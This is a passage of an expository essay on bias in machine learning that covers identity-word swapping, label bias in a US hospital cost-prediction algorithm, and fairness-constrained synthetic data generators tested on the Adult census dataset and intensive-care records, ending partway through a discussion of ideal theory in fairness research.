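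One argument for swapping identity words is that employers and prosecutors react to the race they perceive, which an experimenter can change. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) replies that perceiving somebody's race changes how people read everything else about them. For example, a prosecutor might have files on a Black man and a white man who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the location unsurprising for the Black man but odd for the white man, so giving both files the same location makes them differ in how unusual the arrest seems. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not reject all tests for discrimination, but they want researchers to say what they think race is and to defend their view of which similarities entitle people to equal treatment.

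### Changing a signal without changing race

The best reply comes from Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*. In a 2004 experiment, researchers sent employers CVs with names that sounded either white or Black. CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. Weinberger points out that the researchers changed a signal of race, not anyone's race, and that they could do this without a theory of what the applicant's life would have been like as a member of another race. Similarly, a dealer can find out how much authenticity adds to a painting's price by listing a genuine work as a forgery.

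Weinberger also explains where swapping identities stops working. After the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016, some academics restaged it with a man playing Clinton and a woman playing Trump, using the same words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. But a smile means something different on a man, so it's unclear what else the producers should have changed to make the comparison fair. A CV is easier to swap because it contains few signals, though an employer might still infer race from a college or neighbourhood.

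Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, object that for Weinberger's reply to work in general, he would have to treat everything associated with race, including schooling and social position, as a mere signal of it. That would leave race as little more than appearance and ancestry. They instead treat race as a summary of many lower-level facts, as red is a summary of crimson and scarlet. Changing "red" to "blue" always means changing some particular shade. Similarly, an experimenter can change the race that a CV suggests by changing "Greg" to "Jamal", or Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, and the two edits may have different effects. Mossé and colleagues argue that choosing what to vary is partly a moral decision. They also warn that the CV with the new name may describe very few real people, or none.

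Developers can set aside much of this dispute when training a model. A developer who swaps names on CVs needs only to judge that a name should make no difference to the hiring decision, and need not claim that the copy describes a real Black applicant or shows how the original applicant would have fared. That judgement is a moral one, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann insist, but it is easy to defend for names on job applications.

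Swapping identity words addresses only the cue that the developer changes. Suppose a model that scores CVs out of 100 takes off four points for a name common among Black applicants and six for a degree from Howard, a historically Black university. Training on swapped names can remove the four-point penalty and leave the six-point one. A test that swaps only names will then find no bias. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) notes that foreign schools and career paths can indicate ethnic origin even in job profiles without names and photographs. The dataset's developers swapped only gender and still had to check the results by hand.

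### Which uses survive

Swapping is easiest to justify when the correct answer clearly doesn't depend on the group. One such task is working out whom a pronoun refers to. Models have often made more mistakes when the answer went against a stereotype, as with a female doctor, and *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* reports that swapping reduced that difference. Another is correcting grammar, since whether singular "they" is an error doesn't depend on any theory of gender. In *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023), researchers added sentences with singular "they" to a grammar corrector's training data to reduce its bias on such sentences.

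*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) has a similarly narrow aim for chatbots. If only the words describing the user's group change in a request, the chatbot should behave similarly on the task, though its wording may differ. Standard training with rewards does not enforce this, so the researchers add training objectives that do. Developers still have to decide which requests this should apply to, since someone who asks about hot flashes may need a different answer depending on their sex.

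Developers can also still use swaps to test a model. If changing only the name changes the model's decision, they have found a fault and know which cue caused it. If the decision stays the same, the model has passed the test for that cue only.

Swapping identity words cannot make up for missing data about a group. Suppose a company has 900 CVs from white applicants and 100 from Black applicants. It could copy 800 of the white applicants' CVs and give the copies names typical of Black applicants, so that each group has 900. But eight in nine of the "Black" CVs would then describe white applicants' schools, jobs and promotions, and their labels would record how employers treated white applicants. A model trained on these CVs may learn to ignore names, but it would learn no more about Black applicants' careers than it could from the original 100 CVs.

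## A health-cost algorithm that more Black patients would not have repaired

Many outcomes in real data, like the hiring decisions recorded with CVs, depend on how institutions treated people, and a model that learns to predict them can repeat that treatment. The best-known example is an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive and have few places. Health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

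In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these tools. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see its inputs and predictions, and what later happened to the patients.

### Equal scores for unequally ill patients

The team studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict their total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

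Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the top 3%, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at a given score.

The algorithm nevertheless predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

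Black patients were underrepresented in the programme relative to their need, but not relative to their share of the population. They made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of the top 3%. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list by replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. Ranking everybody by illness would probably give a lower figure, because it would also admit sicker white patients from below the cut-off, whom the simulation left out.

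### What more records would have taught the model

A model trained on too few records of Black patients would probably predict their costs badly, but this one did not. At the median score, the groups' costs differed by only about 3%, far too little to explain the difference in illness.

A simple example shows what extra records would do. Suppose that the same level of need leads to $10,000 of spending in group A and $7,000 in group B. A developer has 900 records from A and 100 from B, all at that level of need. A generator trained on B's records produces synthetic patients who also cost $7,000 on average, and that average stays the same whether the developer adds 800 of them or 80,000. The model's predictions then depend on whether its inputs reveal which group a patient belongs to:

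| Training records | Inputs reveal the group? | Predicted cost, A | Predicted cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 from A, 100 from B | No | $9,700 | $9,700 |
| 900 from A, 900 from B | No | $8,500 | $8,500 |
| 900 from A, 900 from B | Yes | $10,000 | $7,000 |

If the inputs don't reveal the group, equally ill patients get equal scores, and balancing the records only lowers everyone's score. If the inputs do reveal it, patients from B get lower scores than equally ill patients from the other group. The hospital's algorithm was closer to the last row because, although it had no field for race, past costs and patterns of treatment can carry much of the same information.

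More records of B could even make the problem worse. With only 100 records, a learning method that guards against overfitting might treat B's low costs partly as noise and predict $9,000. With 900, it would learn the true average of $7,000, which is a more accurate prediction of cost but a less accurate measure of need. A developer who measured error against recorded costs would conclude that the augmentation had passed the test in the first section.

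Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define label bias formally. Let Y* be the outcome the developer cares about, Ỹ the recorded label and G the patient's group. The label is biased if, for some group g,

P(Y* = Ỹ | G = g) ≠ P(Y* = Ỹ | G ≠ g).

This means the label matches the real outcome, Y*, more often for some people than for others. Nobody can establish this from the data alone, because it depends on what Y* is. Recorded cost is a good label for an insurer planning its budget, but a biased one for a hospital trying to find its sickest patients.

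The same researchers tested what happens when a developer keeps adding labelled records. They used 1,471 tweets, each of which about ten people had marked as offensive or not. For every tweet, they trained on the label from whichever person was most biased against African American English. As they added tweets, the gap in accuracy between dialects grew when measured with more careful labels, though it seemed to shrink when measured with the biased ones. The effect is likely to be smaller in practice because they deliberately chose the most biased labels.

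The biased labels also made the classifier look more accurate on tweets in African American English than on other tweets, when it was actually less accurate. A program that generates extra records for the group with the lowest measured accuracy would therefore have picked the wrong group.

Adding more facts about each patient can fail for a similar reason. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that under label bias an extra input can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of the real outcome. If two patients are equally ill but one lives far from a clinic, a model that includes distance gives that patient a lower score because distance lowers spending, although missed care may well make the patient sicker. They advise leaving out an input if, given the other inputs, its correlations with the label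 and the real outcome have opposite signs.

They also tried this on the hospital data. In the 2023 preprint of the same paper, they trained a simple and a complex model to predict costs, then checked how well each identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. Leaving out inputs improved both accuracy and equity. The patients in this test were synthetic, because the real files are confidential and Obermeyer and colleagues had released a generated copy. The copy evidently preserved the label bias, as an accurate copy would.

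### Predicting illness instead of cost

Changing the outcome that the model predicts worked much better. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients with the same inputs, again without race, and looked at whom each one placed in the top 3%:

| Outcome predicted | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
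| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The Black share nearly doubled even though no Black patients were added to the training data. The model that predicted illness was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that wants to save money. Leaving the decision to doctors had achieved much less. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

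When the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They kept working together, unpaid, to build better health measures into a future version.

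Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) have since used the case to develop a way of spotting a bad label early. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, they took a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients and measured how hard each group's records were for a neural network to learn. Despite the balanced sample, the records of Black and white patients differed significantly in difficulty among patients with high predicted costs, but not among those with many predicted chronic conditions. This evidence is indirect because the method measures patterns in the records, not patients' need for care. The researchers also point out that American and European regulators ask in their guidance for data that represent the intended patients, which does not prevent a developer from choosing a biased outcome for the model to predict.

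Cost models remain in use, and some developers still try to correct them by rebalancing. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* is a study of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The researchers tried removing some white patients' records to reduce racial bias, and they compared predicted with observed costs for each racial group. The hospital's algorithm would have done well on that comparison.

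Illness is a better label than cost, but it can be biased too. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones. According to *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Black patients visit primary-care doctors less often than white patients with the same health-related characteristics. A model trained to predict doctors' diagnoses of diabetes therefore underestimated the disease, as measured by both diagnoses and blood tests, in every group, and most of all in Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Adding each patient's race to the model's inputs did not solve the problem. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) adds that financial incentives affect which diagnoses hospitals record. The true difference in illness at the hospital may therefore have been larger than the recorded one.

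### Generating patients who had equal access

A generator could go further and change the costs themselves. It would keep the illness in a group B patient's record but replace the $7,000 with the $10,000 that the patient would have cost with group A's access to care. A model trained on these records would give equally ill patients equal scores. The new records would be idealised, since they would show spending that never happened.

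To do this, the developer has to decide how much of the gap comes from unequal access, which is hard to determine from the hospital's figures. The gap is $1,801 among patients with the same number of conditions but $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions, so about a third of it reflects which illnesses people had. If the developer had the generator add $1,801 to every Black patient's costs, they would be attributing the whole gap to unequal access. Adding only $1,144 would mean ignoring the possibility that unequal access had affected which illnesses people developed, or which ones doctors found.

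More data of the same kind cannot show how much of the cost gap unequal access explains. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, explain that many different causal models can produce the same dataset, so a developer needs experiments or expert knowledge to choose between them. If nobody has recorded access to care, the developer has to state how ethnicity affects access and how access affects cost. Kusner and Loftus recommend checking how much the results depend on such assumptions. In the example, the corrected cost is $10,000 if unequal access explains the whole gap, $8,500 if it explains half and $7,000 if it explains none. If the programme would select much the same patients in each case, it hardly matters which assumption is right.

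"Equal access" also needs a starting date. Suppose a patient from B has diabetes that good care over the past 20 years would have kept mild. With equal access from this year, the patient's care would cost $10,000. With equal access for the past 20 years, the patient would be healthier and the care might cost only $7,000, so the generator would return the original figure for somebody who is seriously ill now. The first version is clearly the right one for choosing whom to help, but a study of how much past discrimination has harmed people might need the second.

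Taking A's spending as the target is also a moral choice, because it assumes that A gets the right amount of care, though some of it may be unnecessary. Another moral choice is which causes of lower spending to treat as unjust. A long journey to the clinic seems clearly unjust, but a patient who declines surgery may do so out of preference or a well-founded distrust of hospitals.

Finally, generating corrected costs requires a trustworthy measure of need to identify which patients are equally ill. A developer who has that measure for every patient can predict need directly instead of correcting the costs. Generating corrected costs makes more sense when good health measurements exist for only a small sample, or when the aim is to plan a budget for a fairer system.

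### A gap in the data and a gap in the world

A gap in the data exists when the records describe the world badly, for instance because they leave people out. A gap in the world is an inequality that accurate records would also show. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the problem would remain if the records were complete and accurate for everybody. At the hospital it would have, because the lower spending on Black patients was real.

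By contrast, adding data did help a model that reads chest X-rays. Gulamali and colleagues used their measure of learning difficulty to decide which groups' X-rays to add to a training set. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, one model's AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for white patients. The original disparity seems to have come from a gap in the data. In such cases generated records might help too. Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI mitigates representation bias*, report that synthetic patient records made datasets more representative and models fairer. Undiagnosed diabetes is partly a gap in the data and partly a gap in care, because the diagnosis is missing from the record for the same reason that the patient goes untreated.

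One kind of gap in the world is what the political philosopher Iris Marion Young called structural injustice. It exists when institutions and ordinary practices together put a large group at risk of domination, or deprive its members of the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving others more opportunities. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, recount Young's example of Sandy, a mother who needs a home that suits her children and is near her work. Rents are high, public transport is limited and she can't afford a deposit, so she becomes homeless. No landlord has mistreated her and no law discriminates against her, but these conditions together put people in her position at risk of homelessness.

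The low spending on Black patients had similarly mixed causes. Obermeyer and colleagues mention transport, jobs and childcare, which make it harder for poorer patients to see a doctor even when they are insured. They also mention doctors' prejudices and a distrust of medicine that some researchers trace to the Tuskegee study, in which the US government withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. Some of these causes are plainly individual or official wrongs, but the manufacturer's choice of cost as the label was ordinary. Cost was easy to measure, saving money was one of the programme's aims, and an actuaries' review of the ten most widely used algorithms judged them all by how well they predicted cost.

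Lin and Chen argue that AI bias is a form of structural injustice, which occurs when an AI system interacts with other social factors and worsens existing inequalities. On this view, a model can be unfair even if it performs equally well for every group, as the hospital's algorithm did in predicting costs. They conclude that nearly everyone involved in the system, from engineers and executives to governments and citizens, shares responsibility for reforming it, and that people with more power or privilege have more of that responsibility.

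One worry is that any one company can easily ignore a responsibility that everyone shares. Lin and Chen acknowledge that critics have called the idea too vague and have objected to Young's claim that it doesn't involve blame. Young meant it to supplement ordinary liability, not replace it, and the hospital case seems to need both. The manufacturer could change the label on its own and can reasonably be held responsible for doing so, but no software company could fix unequal access to care.

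### Helping patients before institutions change

A better model can help people long before anyone removes the causes of unequal spending. Changing the label required no new law, and it would direct nurses and appointments to people who had been getting too little care.

Lin and Chen accept that technology can help in this way, and cite work by Pierson and colleagues on knee osteoarthritis, which causes more pain in Black and poorer patients than doctors' readings of their X-rays can explain. Doctors read the X-rays using decades-old guidelines based mostly on studies of white British patients. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a model on X-rays from a diverse group of patients, using the pain that patients reported as the label. Its predictions explained much more of the difference in pain than the doctors' readings did, so the X-rays must have contained signs of damage that the guidelines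 do not cover. Both the more varied records and the better label contributed to this result.

Kusner and Loftus warn that an algorithm can also "paper over" a system that needs fundamental change. They consider it a warning sign when ethnicity affects nearly every piece of information in the causal model. Health claims may come close to that, since unequal access to care can affect visits, tests, diagnoses and costs. Some critics would therefore focus on improving access instead. Changing the label took little effort, so the hospital did not have to choose between the two. But the programme's places were still limited, so the new ranking could move help to sicker patients without increasing the total.

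## Census records with the inequality taken out

The corrected hospital costs were hypothetical, but developers already generate records with an inequality removed. Many have tried this on a dataset called Adult, which Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi published in 1996 from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. Its 48,842 records give each person's age, sex, race, education, occupation, working hours, marital status and country of origin, and whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. About 30% of the men did, compared with 11% of the women.

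Women account for about a third of the records but made up nearly half of the American workforce, so they are underrepresented relative to their population share. Adding more women's records from the same survey would correct that but leave the 11% figure unchanged.

### A penalty for unequal rates

Statistical parity holds when the same share of each group gets the favourable outcome. Tiwald, Ebert and Soukup (2021), in *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data*, built it into a generator at MOSTLY AI, an Austrian company that sells synthetic data. A generator normally learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far its records depart from the real ones. They added a second term that grows with the difference between men's and women's rates. They describe this in words, which amount to

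L = w₁ × L_accuracy + w₂ × L_parity,

where L_parity is proportional to |P(high income | man) − P(high income | woman)|. Raising w₂ relative to w₁ makes the rates more equal and the records less realistic.

They generated the file 50 times. About 25% of the generated men and 22% of the generated women had high incomes, so the women's rate was 0.88 of the men's, up from 0.33. Under a common American rule of thumb, it should be at least 0.8. The overall share of high earners stayed the same, so the generator closed the gap partly by reducing the number of high-earning men. In 1,000 records with 667 men and 333 women, the number of high-earning men falls from 200 to 167, and the number of high-earning women rises from 33 to 73. A developer might prefer to raise women's incomes and leave men's alone, but that would raise the overall share.

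The penalty also dealt with a proxy, a column from which a model can guess somebody's sex. Tiwald and colleagues added an artificial column that was 1 for 90% of women and 10% of men. In the generated file, this column still correlated with sex but hardly with income. They also point out that a file can be equal by sex and equal by race while Black women, for example, still do much worse than everyone else. Penalising differences among all four combinations of sex and race reduced this problem but did not remove it.

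The team then trained models to predict income and tested them on real records. The model trained on the generated file was 84.1% accurate, compared with 85.5% for the one trained on the original. The F1 score, which reflects how well a model finds the high earners, fell further, from 67.0% to 59.8%. The scores for men and women were largely similar.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the test records are unequal. A perfect model would predict a high income for 30% of men and 11% of women. If a model predicts high incomes at the same rate for both sexes, its error rates for men and women must add up to at least 19 percentage points. Even if all the errors fall on women, the smaller group, the model is wrong about roughly 6% of the people in the records.

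### Parity in the file but not in the model

MOSTLY AI's co-founder Michael Platzer wrote in 2021 that models trained on fair synthetic data "will be fair by design" (quoted in Tech Brew, *Synthetic data can help create less biased data sets*, 2022). He was more cautious in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald, 2023), which warns about "naively fair" data that satisfy parity themselves but produce models that do not.

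Suppose, for example, that 600 of 1,000 men and 220 of 1,000 women work long hours. Half of the people who work long hours have high incomes, and nobody else does, so 30% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes, which matches the real rates. A developer copies the records of the 110 high-earning women until there are about 381, so that 30% of the women's records show a high income. Every copied record also shows long hours, so the share of women's records with long hours rises from 22% to 39%.

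A model trained on this file learns that 78% of women who work long hours are high earners, compared with 50% of men who do. But only 22% of real women work long hours, so the model gives real women an average 17% chance of being high earners, compared with 30% for men. Its predictions therefore have a 13-point gap between men and women, even though the file has no gap.

In experiments reported in *Fair Synthetic Data Does not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models* (2022), Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues studied TabFairGAN, a generator with a parity penalty much like MOSTLY AI's. Its records came close to parity, but a model trained on them could still give unequal predictions for real people. In one extreme case they describe, the penalty could lead the generator to give every record the most frequent outcome, a low income, which would achieve perfect parity.

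*DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) points out that filling in the sex column at random makes a dataset fair "with respect to itself", because sex then has no connection with income or anything else in the data. But a model trained on that data can still learn that people with certain jobs earn more, and in the real world men hold more of those jobs. Parity therefore has to be measured among the people the model will be used on.

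Krchova and colleagues avoid this problem by changing only incomes. They estimate each generated woman's chance of a high income, raise the women's chances until they are distributed like the men's, and redraw the women's incomes accordingly, leaving the men's unchanged. With XGBoost, a standard learning method, the average gap on real records fell from 0.198 to 0.013, while AUC fell from 0.929 to 0.889. A correction half as strong left a gap of 0.094 and an AUC of 0.911.

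This works, but it has a drawback that the accuracy figures don't show. On average, a woman in the corrected file has a better chance of a high income than a man with the same job, education and hours. A model can reproduce this difference only by using each person's sex or inferring it. Laws against direct discrimination generally forbid treating two otherwise similar people differently because of their sex, so it may be illegal for a developer to use the model.

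### Cutting the paths from sex to income

DECAF, the generator that van Breugel and colleagues built, lets a developer choose which influences of sex to remove. It fills in each record one column at a time, following a diagram of causes. A separate small network produces each column and receives only the columns that the diagram lists as its causes. To cut the link from sex to income, the developer feeds the income network a randomly drawn sex, but the finished record still shows the person's own sex.

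On the Adult file, the team tried three sets of cuts:

- **The direct link.** Sex no longer affects income directly, but it may do so through other columns.
- **All links except accepted ones.** Income may depend on occupation, hours, education and type of employer, but not on sex, marital status or relationship (a column with values such as "husband" and "wife").
- **Every link that carries the influence of sex.** Income may depend on none of these columns.

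The second option requires a moral judgement. If a woman works short hours because she can't find childcare, accepting hours as a reason for lower pay also accepts the effect of the missing childcare. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would go further and question whether sex and working hours are separate things that a diagram can join with an arrow. The team also cut only links involving sex, so the link from race to income remained in the file, though the team calls it "highly problematic" and says the method could remove it.

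In 2021, the results looked very good. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, have since tried the same three cuts on nine generators, including a new one based on diffusion. The table compares the original DECAF with the diffusion version, using models trained on generated records and tested on real ones:

| Links cut | DECAF: gap | DECAF: AUC | Diffusion: gap | Diffusion: AUC |
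|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.198 | 0.781 | 0.159 | 0.805 |
| Direct link | 0.054 | 0.765 | 0.159 | 0.805 |
| All except accepted ones | 0.039 | 0.769 | 0.039 | 0.622 |
| Every link | 0.001 | 0.672 | 0.025 | 0.493 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the two studies used different diagrams and Golob and colleagues report the largest gap among several traits. Still, the newer results are much less encouraging. Removing the direct link had no effect, probably because a column that contains "husband" and "wife" carries nearly the same information as sex. Removing all but the accepted links lowered AUC by 18 points, compared with about one point in 2021.

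Golob and colleagues say that the diffusion version produced the fairest data they tested. But with every link cut, its AUC was 0.493, no better than guessing, and a model that guesses treats men and women alike. They excluded runs in which the model was already poor before the cuts, but not runs in which the cuts made it poor. Their summary gives an average loss in performance of 0.07 to 0.15, but that average includes other generators and a second dataset where the models had less accuracy to lose.

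Predictive accuracy falls so much partly because a cut gives a trained network combinations it has never seen, such as the traits of a typical husband together with a randomly drawn "female". Another type of generator builds its table from counts of selected pairs of columns, so the developer makes the cut before training by leaving out certain pairs. This method lost less accuracy but removed less of the gap. With every link cut, the gap fell from 0.210 to 0.103 and AUC from 0.794 to 0.640.

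A developer can also correct a model's predictions after training. In a benchmark on the Adult dataset, removing every link left a gap of 0.006, while the best such correction left 0.015. This comparison is weak evidence about useful models, because the methods' accuracy was within about one percentage point of 76%, which a program could reach by predicting a low income for everyone. Golob and colleagues give more emphasis to the publisher's control, since whoever downloads a published file can skip a later correction but cannot restore a link that the publisher removed.

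### Female husbands and missing countries

The studies so far mostly checked one relationship, between sex and income. A generator has to reproduce many other relationships at the same time, and combinations of attributes with few records are the easiest to get wrong.

Ericka Johnson and Saghi Hajisharif call the resulting errors "intersectional hallucinations", a term they introduced in 2024. *The ontological politics of synthetic data* (Lee, Hajisharif and Johnson, 2025) describes their experiments in more detail. The researchers made several synthetic versions of what they call the 1990 US adult census data. This dataset appears to be the Adult file, since it has the same income cut-off and categories for occupation and relationship.

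The original contained people from 40 countries, and one of the first synthetic versions contained people from 31. The nine missing countries had few emigrants in the original. Even a perfect generator would be likely to lose some countries. A country with one person in the original has about a 37% chance of dropping out of an equally large random sample, and a country with five has a chance of under 1%. Unless most of the nine had only one or two people, a flaw in the generator caused the loss.

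Lee and colleagues do not say which generator lost the nine countries. They used more than one GAN and report that one of them, TabFairGAN, also tended to lose rare cases. So a generator can reduce the gap between men and women while removing small national groups. The team could bring rare cases back by adjusting the GANs or using a diffusion model, but only because they knew which cases to look for.

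Another version, from a widely used generator called CTGAN, preserved the combination of age, income and sex fairly well, but other combinations changed a lot. The original had one woman recorded as a husband, probably a clerical error, and the synthetic version had 259. It also had 333 people recorded as both single and a husband or wife, including more than 100 never-married husbands on low incomes. The original included widowed women who worked in technical support, but the synthetic version had none.

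The word "intersectional" comes from Black feminist theory, which holds that a person's situation depends on several social positions together. A Black woman may face problems that neither Black men nor white women face, so a file can represent Black people and women accurately as separate groups but still misrepresent Black women. The Adult file's 15 columns form 455 combinations of three and 1,365 combinations of four, each with many possible values. Nobody can check all the resulting subgroups, and many contain too few people for a reliable check.

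Lee and colleagues argue that such errors are inherent in synthetic data, because a file that reproduced every relationship exactly would be a copy, so somebody has to decide which relationships the file must preserve. They conclude that this file might be suitable for research on age, income and sex but not on widows in technical support, and that it should come with information about its errors.

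The effect of these errors on training is harder to judge. The 259 female husbands are probably less than 1% of the file, so they might hardly affect a model that predicts income for the whole population. Pilgram and colleagues (2025), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, found that hallucinations may be very common in synthetic health tables without necessarily making them less useful for predicting patients' outcomes. That result is an average, so predictions could still be worse for people in the affected combinations.

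### Patients lost by the generator

Hospital records have the same problem. In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three GANs on MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They divided patients by race, age, sex and whether they had died, and compared each subgroup's share of the synthetic records, p_s, with its share of the real ones, p_r. They measured the difference as log(p_s/p_r), which is zero when the shares are equal. They call a subgroup highly underrepresented if its synthetic share is less than 80% of its real share. This compares the synthetic records with the hospital's own mix of patients, which may not match the population's.

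All three generators distorted that mix, in different directions. MedGAN produced far too few deceased older Asian patients, while CTGAN produced too many deceased Asian patients in nearly every age group. The choice of generator could therefore change how common deaths appeared to be among the same patients.

To reduce the distortion, Salarian and colleagues adapted Chameleon, the program that fills gaps in collections of portraits. MedEqualizer works in four steps:

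1. It finds every combination of sex, race and age with fewer than 150 real records.
2. It generates additional patients for each of these combinations.
3. It discards generated records that fall outside the region of the real data, and rejects whole batches that a classifier can too easily distinguish from real patients.
4. When every combination has 150 records, it adds the new ones to the real data and trains the generator again on the enlarged set.

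The table shows how many subgroups were far off before and after this treatment, and how many were about right:

| Generator | Highly underrepresented | Highly overrepresented | About right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 25, then 12 | 17, then 14 | 31, then 44 |
| HealthGAN | 24, then 13 | 26, then 15 | 25, then 47 |
| CTGAN | 21, then 16 | 32, then 26 | 22, then 31 |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives the last HealthGAN figure as 38.) The treatment clearly helped, but many subgroups were still far off, especially with CTGAN. In effect, the treatment gives the generator more records of small groups than the hospital had, which offsets some of the losses in the output.

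But for a combination with 30 real patients, 120 of the 150 records are generated, and MedGAN and HealthGAN generate them after training on those 30 patients alone. This bootstrapped augmentation can restore a group's numbers, but it adds no facts about how the group's members fall ill or recover. Salarian and colleagues did not train a diagnostic model on the augmented data, so it's unknown whether patients would benefit.

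### Leaving facts out and putting false ones in

Every dataset leaves out most of the world, so incompleteness alone doesn't make one defective. In her 1987 essay "Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics", the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished abstraction, which leaves something true out of a description, from idealisation, which adds something false, usually something that makes the subject tidier or better than it is. Leaving people's dependence on one another out of a theory of justice is abstraction, while assuming that they are self-sufficient is idealisation. O'Neill thought that all reasoning requires abstraction, and that theorists often idealise while claiming only to abstract.

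The original Adult file abstracts, meaning that it leaves out information without making the remaining entries false. It has no column for access to childcare or for whether an employer paid a woman less than a man for the same work. Its compilers also kept only people who did some paid work, so a woman who had stopped working to look after her children is missing.

A file in which women earn high incomes about as often as men presents an idealised picture of society. A file with every link cut does too, but the picture is stranger, because the women still have the jobs, hours and education of real women in 1994, yet none of these affects what they earn.

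An abstract file can still lead to a false conclusion if its user assumes that a factor missing from the file had no effect. Somebody who sees that women work shorter hours, and has no information about childcare, may conclude that they prefer to. The user, not the file, has in effect assumed that every woman had the childcare she wanted, which is an idealisation. Missing countries can mislead in the same way. A file covering 31 countries is abstract if it is labelled that way, but presenting it as the whole population implies that nobody came from the other nine.

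### When a false income is harmless

Suppose a recruitment site uses predicted income to decide who sees advertisements for well-paid jobs. A model trained on the real file would show them mostly to men, while one trained on a file with parity between men and women can show them to both about equally often. The generated incomes are false, but the site uses them, like a CV with a swapped name, to teach the model how to treat people rather than to describe anyone. Realism matters little for this purpose, and Offenhuber (2025) notes a common claim that unrealistic training data often produce better models than realistic data.

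Idealised data can still do harm when it is used to train a decision rule. Suppose a city uses the same model to find people with low incomes who need help with rent. Of every 1,000 women in the Adult file, about 890 have low incomes. A model that predicts high incomes for 24% of each sex classes only 760 of them as low earners, so it misses at least 130 women who need help. The false incomes are harmless only when the decision should be the same whatever people actually earn.

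The idealised file is wrong for research on inequality. An economist using the file from Tiwald and colleagues would find a gap of about three percentage points between men's and women's rates, instead of about 20.

Errors can be harder to notice when the data is used to test a policy. In the earlier example, half of the people who work long hours have high incomes and nobody else does. Suppose long hours cause the higher incomes, and subsidised childcare would raise the share of women who work long hours from 22% to 40%. The share of women with high incomes would then rise from 11% to 20%. In a file with every link cut, hours have no effect on income, so a simulation of the same policy would show no benefit, and a government that relied on it might cancel a subsidy that works.

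The original file would not settle the matter either, because it has no column for childcare. Researchers can remove an idealisation by going back to the real records, but someone has to collect the data that an abstraction left out.

A publisher who removes a link from the data before release protects women from careless developers, but also prevents economists from finding the inequality. If privacy allows, the publisher could serve both groups by releasing a clearly labelled corrected file and giving researchers access to an uncorrected one.

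### Parity as a picture of a just world

A file with equal incomes shows what one part of a fairer society might look like. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue that research on fair algorithms generally starts from an ideal like this. Political philosophers call this approach ideal theory. The theorist describes a perfectly just world, measures how far the real one falls short, and recommends whatever reduces the distance. In machine learning, the just world has some kind of parity between groups, the fairness gap measures the distance from it, and the developer adjusts the algorithm to shrink that gap. The parity penalty in a generator's loss follows this pattern closely.

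Fazelpour and Lipton identify three difficulties. First, an ideal can miss injustices that it doesn't describe. They imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant regardless of the facts. This judge treats all groups equally but wrongs many defendants. A generator that gives everybody a low income passes the parity test for the same reason.

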